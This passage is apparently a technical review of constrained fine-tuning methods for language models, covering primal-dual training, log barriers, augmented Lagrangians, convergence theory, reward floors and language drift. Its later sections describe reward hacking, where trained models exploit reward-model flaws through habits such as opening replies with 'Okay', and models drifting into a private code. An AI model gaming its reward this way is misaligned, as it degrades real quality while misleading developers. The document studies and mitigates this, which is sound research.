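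In this problem, the model does not settle if the step size $\eta_\lambda$ is above about 5.9. This limit depends on the curvature of the loss and the units of the reward. Doubling every score and the floor has the same effect as quadrupling $\eta_\lambda$, so a step size that works for one reward model may fail for another.

Dhillon and colleagues call primal-dual training "extremely sensitive to the choice of the learning rate". They say this from experience and don't report a comparison of learning rates. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* likewise describes oscillation or overly cautious updates when tuning is poor. Both groups propose an alternative, so they had less reason to tune primal-dual training well, but the two-response problem shows that the difficulty is real.

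Training can also oscillate because the multiplier changes again before the model has fully adapted. The work on optimistic primal-dual training illustrates this with a problem in which one player maximises $xay$ over $x$ and the other minimises it over $y$. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, each round multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1 + \eta^2 a^2}$. This factor is greater than 1 however small the steps are, so the players spiral outwards.

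Curvature in the objective dampens this rotation, but the curvature may be very small. The same work gives an example with two possible answers, where the first has the higher reward but the model is allowed to choose it at most 30 per cent of the time, which is how often the reference model chooses it. The KL penalty has a weight of only 0.05. The correct multiplier is 1, but the first answer's probability at the optimum would be 54 per cent with a multiplier of 0.95 and 14 per cent with a multiplier of 1.05. Plain primal-dual training with step sizes of 0.6 did not converge.

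The proposed remedy replaces the latest gradient $g_t$ in the multiplier's update with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. This "optimistic" rule is based on the assumption that the next change in the gradient will resemble the last one. It converged in the two-answer example, and in a test on a 7-billion-parameter model it gave higher reward and safety scores than plain primal-dual training. The step sizes in that test were deliberately large enough to destabilise the plain method, so the result is evidence that the optimistic rule tolerates poor tuning better, but it doesn't show an advantage when both methods are well tuned.

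### The log barrier

Dhillon and colleagues avoid a separately learned multiplier. Their method, L3M (Lagrange Large Language Model), adds a term to the loss that grows as the average reward approaches the floor from above. Let $C(\theta) = b - J(\theta)$ be the shortfall, which is negative when the model exceeds the floor. The relaxed log barrier is

$$\mathcal{B}_{\mu,s}(z) = \begin{cases} -\mu \log(-z), & z \leq -s \\[2pt] \dfrac{\mu}{s}\,z + \mu - \mu\log s, & z > -s, \end{cases} \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{B}_{\mu,s}}{dz} = \frac{\mu}{\max(-z,\,s)}.$$

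An ordinary log barrier, $-\mu\log(-z)$, is infinite at the floor and undefined below it, which is a problem because an untrained model often starts below. The relaxed version continues as a straight line from a distance $s$ above the floor, so it gives a finite gradient everywhere. L3M sets $s = \mu^2$ and, with $k$ constraints, minimises

$$L_{\text{sup}}(\theta) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{B}_{\mu,\mu^2}\big(C_i(\theta)\big).$$

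The gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{sup}}(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \hat\lambda_i \nabla C_i(\theta), \qquad \hat\lambda_i = \frac{\mu}{k\,\max\big(-C_i(\theta),\,\mu^2\big)}.$$

This is the gradient of the Lagrangian with $\hat\lambda_i$ in place of the multiplier, so the trainer can compute the weight from the current average reward. The weight is small when the average reward is well above the floor. It is $1/(k\mu)$ when the average reward is within $\mu^2$ of the floor or below it.

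The parameter $\mu$ controls how sharply the barrier rises at the floor. As $\mu \to 0$, the barrier becomes zero above the floor and infinite below it, which enforces the constraint exactly. Starting with a tiny $\mu$ would make training unstable, because a model below the floor would get an enormous weight. The textbook procedure minimises the loss for one value of $\mu$, lowers $\mu$, and repeats from the new solution. L3M takes a single step at each value and lowers $\mu$ exponentially from 1 to $10^{-6}$ over the run.

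In the two-response problem, the minimum for a given $\mu$ satisfies $L'(p) = \mu/\max(p - 0.3,\, \mu^2)$. Its solutions are:

| $\mu$ | $p$ | Implied multiplier | Supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.316 | 1.00 | 0.457 |
| 0.5 | 0.565 | 1.89 | 0.805 |
| 0.1 | 0.383 | 1.20 | 0.531 |
| 0.01 | 0.310 | 0.98 | 0.451 |
| 0.001 | 0.301 | 0.96 | 0.442 |
| Limit as $\mu \to 0$ | 0.300 | 0.952 | 0.441 |

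For small $\mu$, the solution approaches the constrained optimum from above, and its distance to the floor shrinks roughly in proportion to $\mu$. The path is less regular at its start, where $\mu$ is larger. At $\mu = 1$ the solution is on the straight part of the barrier, which acts as a fixed weight of 1 on the reward. At $\mu = 0.5$ the barrier pushes the reward far above the floor and nearly doubles the supervised loss. L3M need not follow this path closely, since it never finishes minimising at any one value of $\mu$.

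Dhillon and colleagues argue that their multipliers satisfy complementary slackness by design. On the curved part of the barrier, the multiplier times the distance above the floor is always $\mu/k$, which goes to zero. But this holds for any model above the floor, even a badly trained one. The implied multiplier is correct only if the model has also reached the point where the supervised loss and the barrier balance.

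### How L3M works in practice

L3M departs from these formulas in four ways. First, it flips a fair coin at each step to choose whether to follow the gradient of the supervised loss or that of the constraints. Training needs twice as many steps, but each step takes less compute because it evaluates only one part of the loss. Choosing at random halves both gradients on average, so the implied multiplier doesn't change.

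The coin makes it possible to clip the two gradients separately, which Dhillon and colleagues do because the gradients can differ greatly in size. Clipping shortens any gradient whose norm exceeds a set limit, here 1, to that limit.

L3M also divides the log-probability of each sampled response by the response's length, to prevent a bias related to length. This changes what the constraint steps reduce. Dividing by the length $|y|$ turns the policy gradient of the average shortfall into the gradient of

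$$\mathbb{E}\big[(b - r(x,y))/|y|\big].$$

Unlike in an ordinary policy gradient, the constant $b$ changes the average direction here, and a positive $b$ favours longer responses. The weight $\hat\lambda$ still depends on the undivided average reward, so the floor still applies to that average, although the steps towards it are somewhat skewed.

The weight has the average reward in its denominator, so noise from one small batch could change the weight drastically. L3M therefore estimates the average reward with an exponential moving average over the latest and earlier batches. The batch size is 64 and the smoothing factor is 0.1, which by the usual convention means the newest batch contributes 10 per cent of the average. Including older batches reduces the noise, but their scores come from slightly older versions of the model.

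Separate clipping can change the implied multiplier, a possibility Dhillon and colleagues do not discuss. If the trainer clips the constraint gradient after multiplying it by $\hat\lambda$, the ratio between the two parts changes whenever their norms exceed 1 by different factors. Suppose the gradient of the supervised loss has norm 2 and the weighted constraint gradient has norm 10. Clipping halves the first and divides the second by ten, so the effective multiplier is a fifth of $\hat\lambda$. With exact gradients and one constraint, this would not matter at the solution, because the two gradients there have equal length and opposite directions, and clipping scales them equally. Gradients from samples are noisy, however, and the policy gradient is usually noisier, so clipping can still scale the two differently.

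While the reward is above the floor, the barrier largely compensates for clipping. If clipping weakens the constraint by a factor of five, the model moves closer to the floor until $\hat\lambda$ is large enough. In the two-response problem with $\mu = 0.01$, $p$ then settles at 0.302 instead of 0.310. Below the floor, the barrier can't compensate, because clipping limits the step to a norm of 1 even when the formula gives a weight of up to a million late in training. If most of the constraint gradient is noise, the useful part of that step may be too weak to offset the supervised loss, and the model could stay below the floor.

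Late in training, noise in the average reward matters as much as clipping. For the two-response problem at $p = 0.3$, a moving average over batches of 64 has a standard error of about 0.013. For about two thirds of L3M's schedule, $\mu is well below that, and the barrier depends on a distance from the floor that is too small for the trainer to measure. At $\mu = 0.001$, an estimate 0.013 above the floor gives a weight of 0.08, and an estimate 0.013 below it gives 1,000. The barrier then has almost no effect when the measured reward is above the floor and causes a full-size clipped step when it is below, so the share of steps spent below the floor matters more than the value of $\hat\lambda$.

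*Constraint-Rectified Training*, which shortens a model's reasoning, uses a switch from the start. At each step, it compares the current model's accuracy with that of a frozen reference model on the same batch. If the current model is worse by more than a tolerance, the trainer takes a step towards higher accuracy. Otherwise it takes one towards shorter responses. The method has no multiplier to tune, but the proportion of constraint steps has the same role. If the trainer applied this rule to the two-response problem with unclipped steps, $p$ would hover around 0.30 and about 49 per cent of the steps would go to the reward, because $0.49/0.51$ is close to the multiplier of 0.952. L3M's coin, by contrast, gives each part half of the steps whether or not the model meets the floor.

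### The augmented Lagrangian and per-example multipliers

For their pointwise constraints, Hounie and colleagues give each of the $N$ training examples a multiplier $\lambda_i$. If $v_i$ is the amount by which example $i$ violates its limit (negative when there is room to spare), the augmented Lagrangian adds the following term to the example's ordinary loss:

$$\alpha\Big(v_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{2\alpha}\Big)_+^2 - \frac{\lambda_i^2}{4\alpha}.$$

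The subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero, and $\alpha > 0$ is a constant. Multiplying out the square gives $\lambda_i v_i + \alpha v_i^2$, the usual Lagrangian term plus a quadratic one. When an example satisfies its limit by more than $\lambda_i/2\alpha$, the term is constant and does not affect the model.

A run consists of these steps:

1. Start with a multiplier for every example, for instance zero.
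2. Take a few gradient steps on the average loss. The constraint gradient of example $i$ has the weight $\max(0,\, \lambda_i + 2\alpha v_i)$.
3. Raise the multipliers of examples that violate their limits and lower the others. With a step size of $2\alpha$, the new multiplier is $\max(0,\, \lambda_i + 2\alpha v_i)$, the weight from step 2.
4. Return to step 2.

The quadratic term helps with problems that are not convex, such as Ramirez and colleagues' problem of minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ with a limit on $\sin x$. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is $x = \pi/6$, and the matching multiplier is 0.577. At that multiplier, the ordinary Lagrangian has a maximum at $\pi/6$, so any optimiser minimising it moves away from that point. The quadratic term adds upward curvature around the limit. For $\alpha$ above 0.77, $\pi/6$ becomes a local minimum, and for $\alpha$ above about 2.3 it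 is the lowest point on the interval.

The quadratic term can also steady the multiplier in a convex problem. In the two-response problem with a single average constraint, $\alpha = 5$, a multiplier step of 10 and full minimisation between updates give successive values of $p$ of 0.227, 0.282 and 0.296. This step is larger than the one that made plain primal-dual training cycle forever, but the quadratic term pulls the model back as soon as it moves away from the floor.

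Nobody can compute in advance how large $\alpha$ has to be for a language model. Hounie and colleagues keep it fixed and report that its value had little effect on their results, and that the augmented Lagrangian worked better than the ordinary one in their experiments. The same scheme can include a learned relaxation of the limits, which the next section covers, by rescaling and penalising the multipliers.

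Per-example multipliers are harder to combine with a reward. Hounie and colleagues constrain quantities that need no sampling, but to enforce a minimum reward on every prompt, the trainer would have to sample many responses to each one to know whether the model meets the minimum. The multipliers also need repeated visits to the same examples. In a single pass over the data, as in L3M, each multiplier that starts at zero would change at most once, after the trainer had already used its example, so only the quadratic penalty would have any effect.

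### A learned balance without a threshold

He, Feng and Li (2025), in *AMFT*, leave out the floor and learn the balance itself. Their method, adaptive meta fine-tuning, minimises

$$(1-m)\,L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + m\,L_{\text{sup}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is a loss that falls as the reward rises and $m$ is the share of the weight given to imitation. After a short supervised warm-up, each step uses both a batch of demonstrations and a batch of the model's own answers. The trainer first updates $m$ and then the model.

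The update of $m$ has two parts. One estimates how a small change in $m$ would affect $U$, the average reward on a separate validation set, looking one model update ahead. If $L_{\text{RL}}$ is simply $-J$, this estimate is

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial m} \approx \eta_\theta\, \nabla U \cdot \big(-\nabla L_{\text{sup}} - \nabla J\big).$$

A step along $-\nabla L_{\text{sup}}$ is imitation and a step along $\nabla J$ is reward training, so $m$ rises only if imitation would improve the validation reward more than reward training would. This estimate takes a lot of computation, so the trainer makes it only periodically. Between estimates, $m$ is adjusted using the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. According to He and colleagues, $m$ should rise when the entropy is above a target, because imitation stabilizes the model, and fall when it is below. But their printed formula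 adds a positive multiple of the target minus the entropy, which does the opposite, so anyone reimplementing the method would first need to decide which sign to use.

He and colleagues interpret $m$ as a learned Lagrange multiplier for a limit on the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the model. More exactly, the multiplier would be the ratio $m/(1-m)$, so the multiplier of 1.05 for a cap on the supervised loss in the two-response problem would correspond to $m = 0.51$. But their method adjusts $m$ using the validation reward and the entropy. It sets no limit on the divergence, so $m$ cannot respond to a violated limit as a Lagrange multiplier would.

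The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, for 500 steps. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and on three benchmarks of more general reasoning.

| Method | Mathematics (%) | General reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 54.1 | 49.0 |
| Reward training only | 48.9 | 49.3 |
| Supervised, then reward training | 54.6 | 54.6 |
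| SRFT (sets the balance from entropy) | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| AMFT | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| AMFT without the validation estimate | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| AMFT without the entropy term | 55.0 | 57.5 |

AMFT clearly outperformed two-stage training. Its lead over SRFT is less certain, because He and colleagues copied SRFT's figures from the original paper and don't report the spread across runs for any method. The last two rows suggest that the validation estimate accounts for only part of the gain, since removing the entropy term hurt performance more than removing the estimate did. During training, $m$ moved smoothly from mostly imitation to mostly reward.

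He and colleagues also tested an 11-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text. In a card game with altered visuals, AMFT won 70.3 per cent of the time, against 52.0 per cent for training in two stages. They also claim that AMFT needs less computation, reporting that it reached a 60 per cent win rate in this game after about 15,800 sampled answers, while two-stage training took about 21,800. But in the main results two-stage training never reached 60 per cent, so the claimed saving is doubtful.

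Without a threshold, a developer can't state what the model must achieve, and training has no criterion for when the model has achieved enough. The two-response problem is an extreme case. If the validation reward alone controls $m$, every imitation step above $p = 0.10$ lowers the reward, so $m$ falls to its minimum. With a minimum of 0.1, the model eventually gives response B 90 per cent of the time, although only 10 per cent of the demonstrations do. This outcome may be right for mathematics problems with a reliable answer key, because the demonstrations are only a means to correct answers, but it is wrong if the demonstrations define how the model should behave.

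Earlier methods in AMFT's comparison share this gap but use other signals, such as the size of the gradient or whether the model's own answers earn any reward. The online refiner of Ma and colleagues (2026) also has this gap, and it adjusts imitation based on the errors in the model's responses.

### Convergence results

Convergence theorems for constrained alignment mostly concern methods that maximise a reward with a KL penalty. The strongest result is for optimistic primal-dual training. It assumes that some policy exceeds every floor by a margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability. If the optimiser can also choose freely among all policies, the distance from the best policy and the correct multipliers shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. The guarantee applies to the last model of the run, which is the one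 a developer would deploy.

For a neural network, the guarantee is only that training converges to a neighbourhood of the solution. The neighbourhood's size depends on errors in the updates and on the minimum probability of a response. The 2019 experiments of Ziegler and colleagues had $10^{113}$ possible continuations, so that minimum can't exceed $10^{-113}$ in their setting, and the neighbourhood could be very large. The result also relies on strong duality for parameterised policies, which, as the previous section explained, does not follow from the stated assumptions. Also, the proof concerns natural policy gradients, which account for how each parameter changes the policy, but the experiments used a more common kind of update.

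In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) prove a weaker kind of convergence. Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. After each round of training, the method estimates the average cost from human judgements of sampled responses and adjusts the multiplier accordingly, within fixed bounds. After $K$ rounds, it returns one of the $K$ models at random. That model's expected loss of reward and its violation of the limit are at most a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$ plus errors from the limited data.

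A randomly chosen model may satisfy the constraint only on average. When primal-dual training cycled in the two-response problem, $p$ alternated between 0.10 and 0.50. Choosing between those two models at random gives an average $p$ of exactly 0.3, which meets the floor, but half of the time the developer gets the model with $p = 0.10$, far below it.

The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies the limit with room to spare, that the developer knows a bound on the multiplier, that rewards and costs are bounded, and that human choices follow a standard statistical model. Du and colleagues leave neural network policies to future work. The errors depend on how well the preference data cover the possible responses. They also grow with the square root of the number of possible prompt-response pairs, which makes the bound uninformative for a real language model. A variant that collects new preference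 data during training removes the dependence on the original data's coverage. In their experiments, Du and colleagues used either fixed multipliers from 1 to 4 or a short adaptive run with a learned cost model in place of human judgements, so they did not test the theorem's procedure.

For the augmented Lagrangian, Hounie and colleagues rely on earlier proofs that the multipliers converge if $\alpha$ is large enough. The model need only approximately minimise the loss between multiplier updates, as long as the approximation improves sufficiently over time. Taking a small, fixed number of model steps per update does not ensure that improvement.

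L3M has no convergence guarantee. Dhillon and colleagues cite a proof for a barrier method that also takes a single step at each value of $\mu$, but it covers only simple upper and lower bounds on individual variables. A limit on the average reward of a neural network's own responses is much harder to handle. The trained models in their experiments met the required minimum average rewards, but a developer has to check this on fresh prompts each time they use the method.

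## Setting the threshold and recognising a bad one

Primal-dual training, the log barrier and the augmented Lagrangian all require the developer to set a threshold. To choose a reward floor, she first measures the average reward of a model trained only with supervision. She then finds the highest achievable reward and the level above which a higher reward no longer means better text. A useful floor lies above the supervised model's reward and below both of those levels.

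The supervised model is a better baseline than the untuned one, because imitation can raise or lower the reward. Measuring its average reward takes many samples. In the two-response problem where 10 per cent of the demonstrations choose B, the supervised model has an average reward of 0.10. An estimate from a single batch of 64 responses has a standard error of about 0.04, which is too large to tell whether the model already meets a floor of 0.13. With 1,000 responses, the standard error falls to 0.01.

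For the upper end, the developer can train a copy of the model on the reward alone and note where the reward levels off. If people or a stronger model also rate saved versions of that copy, the developer can see where quality stops improving.

### A floor that cannot be met

Suppose the developer sets a floor of 1.2 in the two-response problem, where no policy can earn more than 1. The shortfall is never less than 0.2, so every update of the multiplier adds at least $0.2\,\eta_\lambda$, and the multiplier grows without limit. When it reaches 10, the model gives B with probability 0.91 and the supervised loss is 2.19. When it reaches 100, the probability is 0.99 and the loss is 4.24. This 0.08 gain in reward nearly doubles the supervised loss, and the model still misses the floor. The mistake is obvious here, but it is harder to spot with a learned reward model, which usually has no known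 maximum.

If the floor is unreachable, the training logs show the multiplier climbing in an almost straight line while the average reward levels off below the floor and the supervised loss keeps rising. With a reachable floor, the multiplier also rises at first, but its climb slows as the shortfall shrinks. L3M's weight is less informative because it equals $1/(k\mu)$ whenever the reward is below the floor. It therefore grows as the schedule lowers $\mu$, even if the floor is reachable and clipping is holding the model back. With L3M, the developer has to compare the floor with the reward the reward-only copy reached.

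Two thresholds can also conflict, even when each is easy to meet alone. For example, no model can have an average length of both at least 100 tokens and at most 50. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, encountered a milder case when they searched for pairs of thresholds automatically. Random starting values led to pairs that the model could not reach, which wasted much of the run. They instead started the search near the model's scores before training and allowed each pair at most an eighth of the training steps. A developer who sets a floor by hand can similarly start slightly above the supervised model's reward and raise the floor only after the model has met it.

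### A floor that is already met

If supervised training alone earns enough reward to meet the floor, the multiplier ends the run at zero and the constraint doesn't change the result. The multiplier may still be positive early on if the untuned model starts below the floor. With a log barrier, the reward's weight shrinks in proportion to $\mu$ but never reaches zero.

An inactive floor is a failure only if the developer expected the constraint to improve the model. If she did, she has to raise the floor or, where a good average hides bad responses, switch to a chance or pointwise constraint. Otherwise the floor requires only the sampling needed to check it, and it protects the model if a later set of demonstrations is worse.

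### Proxy points

A model can also meet its reward floor by writing worse text. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation leads models to exploit small flaws in that approximation systematically. The logged reward looks healthy throughout, so to notice the problem the developer needs a second measure of quality that training does not optimise, such as human ratings or an external benchmark. A fall in this measure while the reward keeps rising is a sign of reward hacking.

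Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "proxy point" for the value of a reward beyond which more reward lowers true quality. They studied proxy points with GPT-2, a small early language model, and DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. Given a short stretch of conversation, the model wrote the next utterance, which was scored by two rewards. METEOR measures how much the generated utterance overlaps with the real one in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier assigns both utterances the same purpose, such as informing or asking, and 0 otherwise. Because collecting human ratings would have been expensive, the researchers estimated true quality by averaging six automatic measures, three of overlap with the real utterance and three of variety.

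To find the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues trained the model on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and plotted the quality score against the reward. For both rewards, quality rose and then fell as the reward increased. But the rewards are correlated, so the best value of one depends on the value of the other. They therefore fitted a smooth surface to quality as a function of both rewards, left out regions with little data, and took the surface's highest point, where METEOR was 0.23 and intent was 0.48.

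They then used these values as thresholds in several objectives:

- **Floors:** stay as close as possible to the initial model, measured by KL divergence, while each reward is at or above its proxy point. This resembles a supervised loss with a reward floor, except that the initial model replaces the demonstrations.
- **Exact targets:** stay as close as possible to the initial model while each reward equals its proxy point. The multipliers can be negative here, and so can push a reward down.
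- **Ceilings:** maximise a weighted sum of the rewards while neither exceeds its proxy point and the KL divergence stays below a limit.

Exact targets gave the best quality at the end of training, slightly ahead of floors. Both beat ordinary reward training with fixed weights. Moskovitz and colleagues tried ten settings for that baseline and kept the best, which took as many runs as finding the proxy points. With floors, the intent reward kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain why floors did slightly worse than exact targets. Overshooting is less likely with a single floor, because the pull towards the initial model or the demonstrations brings the reward back down to the floor. With two correlated rewards, raising one to its floor can push the other too high. Ceilings did worse than either exact targets or floors, probably because the objective pushed up the same rewards that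 the constraints held down, and the multipliers oscillated.

Moving the exact targets by 10 per cent in either direction reduced quality. With lower targets, quality rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the result for higher targets to the rewards passing the range in which they are useful. However, those targets, about 0.25 for METEOR and 0.53 for intent, seem to lie beyond the scores in their plots, so the model may also have been unable to reach them. In training three times as long, exact targets remained more stable than fixed weights, although in one of three runs METEOR fell below its threshold after about twice the normal length.

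Finding proxy points this way takes several full runs. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the thresholds within a single run of double length. The trainer waits until the model reaches a pair of thresholds, measures quality, and uses Nelder–Mead, a standard search rule, to propose the next pair. This method found good thresholds with much less computation. However, they caution that few pairs were reachable at all, so the starting values may already have included a good one.

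The weakest part of this work is the quality score. Moskovitz and colleagues chose its components so that quality would fall when either reward rose too far, and they state that it does not model human preferences. In one sample conversation, a speaker is upset about not getting into a university. The reply "What do you mean? Did something happen to you?" scored 0.62, while a nearly meaningless reply about the place not being big enough for a professor scored 0.66. The experiment is therefore good evidence that thresholds can prevent a decline in a chosen measure, but it provides little evidence about whether readers would prefer the text.

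A later comparison in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used a reward model based on a large language model and measured quality with a second, "gold" reward model. It repeated the search several times and kept the most cautious proxy point, which is sensible when estimates vary between runs. Even a gold standard has limits because, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out, the labels people give can differ from what they actually want.

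A proxy point also depends on how the model reached it. A model that reaches an intent score of 0.48 while staying near the demonstrations may write better text than one that reaches the same score through reward training alone. The developer should therefore measure quality again during the constrained run, and lower the floor if quality peaks before the model reaches it.

### Penalties that change during training

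Instead of limiting the reward, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, penalise the particular habits that inflate it. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for unwanted habits in the responses that scored above the average for their prompt, and describes at most one new penalty in words. A smaller model then checks every response against the list of active penalties. The training reward is

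$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - w \sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y),$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w = 0.5$ is a fixed penalty, but the list changes. A penalty leaves it when none of the sampled responses shows the habit any more.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and, separately, on creative writing. They judged quality with an external benchmark for each task. In the table, "end" is the average over the last 50 steps.

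| Task and method | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at end | Reward at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, about 60 per cent of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The same language model proposed the penalties and scored the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method. But a different judge, Kimi K3, also gave the version with penalties a higher score at the last step, 4.06 to 3.54.

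These results complicate the idea of a single proxy point, because quality depends on which habits produced the reward as well as on its size. Stopping the reward-only counselling run at its best moment would have given a benchmark score of 3.69, which is lower than the penalised model's score at the end of training. However, the experiments compared penalties only with training on the reward model alone, so they don't show whether penalties would beat a well-chosen floor.

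Baldo and colleagues also trained the counselling model on conversations with a user simulator, a language model that plays the patient. The counselling model wrote up to four replies per conversation, and its reward was their average score. A penalty counted once per conversation, however many replies triggered it. The reward model could now see earlier replies, so it might have marked down repetition, but under the reward model alone the benchmark score still rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. With penalties, the benchmark score stayed high. Some of the habits were the same as in single-turn training, such as packing several questions into one reply.

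Correcting the reward model did not solve the problem either. Baldo and colleagues retrained it on the original 30,000 or so comparisons plus about 15,000 new ones that marked the discovered habits as worse. Its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent, and the policy then exploited mostly different habits.

### Learned relaxation

When only a few examples make a constraint impossible, lowering the threshold for every example gives away too much. Hounie and colleagues avoid this with the relaxation $u$ described earlier, which costs $\beta u^2$ per example. For an example with multiplier $\lambda$, loosening the limit by $u$ lowers the Lagrangian by $\lambda u$, so the best amount is

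$$u = \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 10$, an example with a multiplier of 4 gets a relaxation of 0.2, and an example with a multiplier of 0.4 gets 0.02.

The relaxation also keeps the multiplier finite when the limit cannot be met. If the developer relaxes the impossible floor of 1.2 in the two-response problem with $\beta = 10$, training settles at $p = 0.87$, with a multiplier of 6.7 and a supervised loss of 1.83. However, the relaxation no longer enforces a reachable floor exactly. With a floor of 0.3, the solution is $p = 0.26$ for $\beta = 10$ and 0.295 for $\beta = 100$.

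The trainer does not have to store $u$. In the augmented Lagrangian, solving for $u$ multiplies each example's constraint weight by $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ and adds a penalty on large multipliers, which direct calculation shows is $\lambda^2/(4(\alpha+\beta))$ per example. Hounie and colleagues' printed formula has an extra factor of $\beta$ in the denominator. This appears to be a mistake, because when $\alpha$ is zero the formula gives the wrong penalty for the ordinary Lagrangian.

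In Hounie and colleagues' safety task, strict pointwise limits made 96 per cent of responses harmless, with a KL divergence of 0.2 from the original model on ordinary instructions. Relaxing the limits with a squared cost reduced these figures to 77 per cent and 0.12 at $\beta = 20$, and to 60 per cent and 0.087 at $\beta = 10$. For a safety requirement, the smaller divergence does not justify the drop in harmless responses. A squared cost is almost flat near zero, so every example with a positive multiplier gets some relaxation, whether or not it is an outlier. A cost of $\beta u$ would keep the limit strict until the multiplier reached $\beta$, as with the one-sided fixed penalty described earlier. The squared cost looks better suited to softer requirements. When Hounie and colleagues trained a model to decide whether to call an external tool, the relaxed version matched or beat the strict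 one on every type of prompt.

### Language drift and its early remedies

Reward training can also move a model away from ordinary language, which is called language drift. If the reward depends only on whether a task succeeds, the model can change what words mean or stop following grammar without losing reward. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, studied this in a translation game. One model translates French into English, and another translates that English into German. Training scores only the German, so the two models can gradually replace the English with a private code.

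One existing remedy, supervised self-play, adds a fixed-weight supervised loss on human text. It preserved the English for about 150,000 training steps, but then the English suddenly collapsed. A larger weight only delayed the collapse and made the German worse.

Another remedy, seeded iterated learning, copies the model and trains the copy, called the teacher, on the task for a while. The original model, called the student, then learns to imitate the teacher's output, and the cycle repeats. Imitation is expected to pass on the regular parts of the teacher's language more readily than its oddities. The method prevented the collapse, but the resulting model gave human translations a lower probability than a model trained with supervised self-play did.

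Lu and colleagues combined seeded iterated learning with supervised self-play by keeping the supervised loss while the teacher trains. The combined method avoided the collapse and produced the best English, with a similar score on the German. It gave human translations a higher probability than seeded iterated learning did, but a lower one than supervised self-play did.

At the moment of collapse, the gradients of the task loss and the supervised loss began to point in opposite directions. Under a constraint, opposing gradients are a warning sign only if the supervised loss on human text is also rising, because the two gradients are exactly opposed at the solution. Lu and colleagues suspected that the conflict arose because the human text was general while the task used image captions, but they did not establish this. If they were right, demonstrations closer to the task would help more than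 a larger weight on the supervised loss. They did not test a cap on the supervised loss, which would have raised that weight automatically as the fit to human text worsened.

### A cap on drift also caps the reward

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that such a cap always costs some reward. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. The model writes out its reasoning $z$ and then an answer $y$, and its drift is

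$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{H}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big],$$

where $P_{\text{H}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. This is the excess supervised loss on human text. Capping drift is therefore the same as maximising reward under a cap on the excess supervised loss, with human text as the demonstrations.

The proof makes these assumptions:

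- The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.
- The vocabulary and the lengths of prompts, reasoning and answers are finite.
- People give every possible combination of reasoning and answer some probability, however small, and so does every model under the cap.
- Every possible answer has some chance of being the correct one, but the chances are not all equal.

The policy with the highest reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct. It gives every other answer probability zero, so its drift is infinite and no finite cap allows it. Mixing a little of this policy into the best policy under a given cap produces a policy with a higher expected reward, because expected reward is linear in the policy. The mixture must therefore exceed the cap, but its drift is still finite, so a looser cap set at that drift allows a higher reward.

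A developer who maximises reward under a cap on the supervised loss can therefore always gain reward by loosening the cap, and the multiplier on the cap never reaches zero. The cap reduces reward by an amount that depends on the task. Sullivan and Koller do not derive this amount or test the theorem experimentally. In the two-response problem, the amount depends heavily on how often the demonstrations already choose the rewarded response.

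| Average reward | Excess supervised loss when 10% of demonstrations choose B | Excess supervised loss when 60% choose B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.76 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 3.82 | 1.18 |
| 0.999 | 5.89 | 2.09 |

The multiplier is the reward gained per unit of extra loss, and it helps the developer choose the cap. When B is the choice in 10 per cent of the demonstrations, the multiplier falls from 1.05 at a reward of 0.30 to 0.11 at a reward of 0.90. The developer can loosen the cap until loosening it further would gain too little reward to justify the worse fit.

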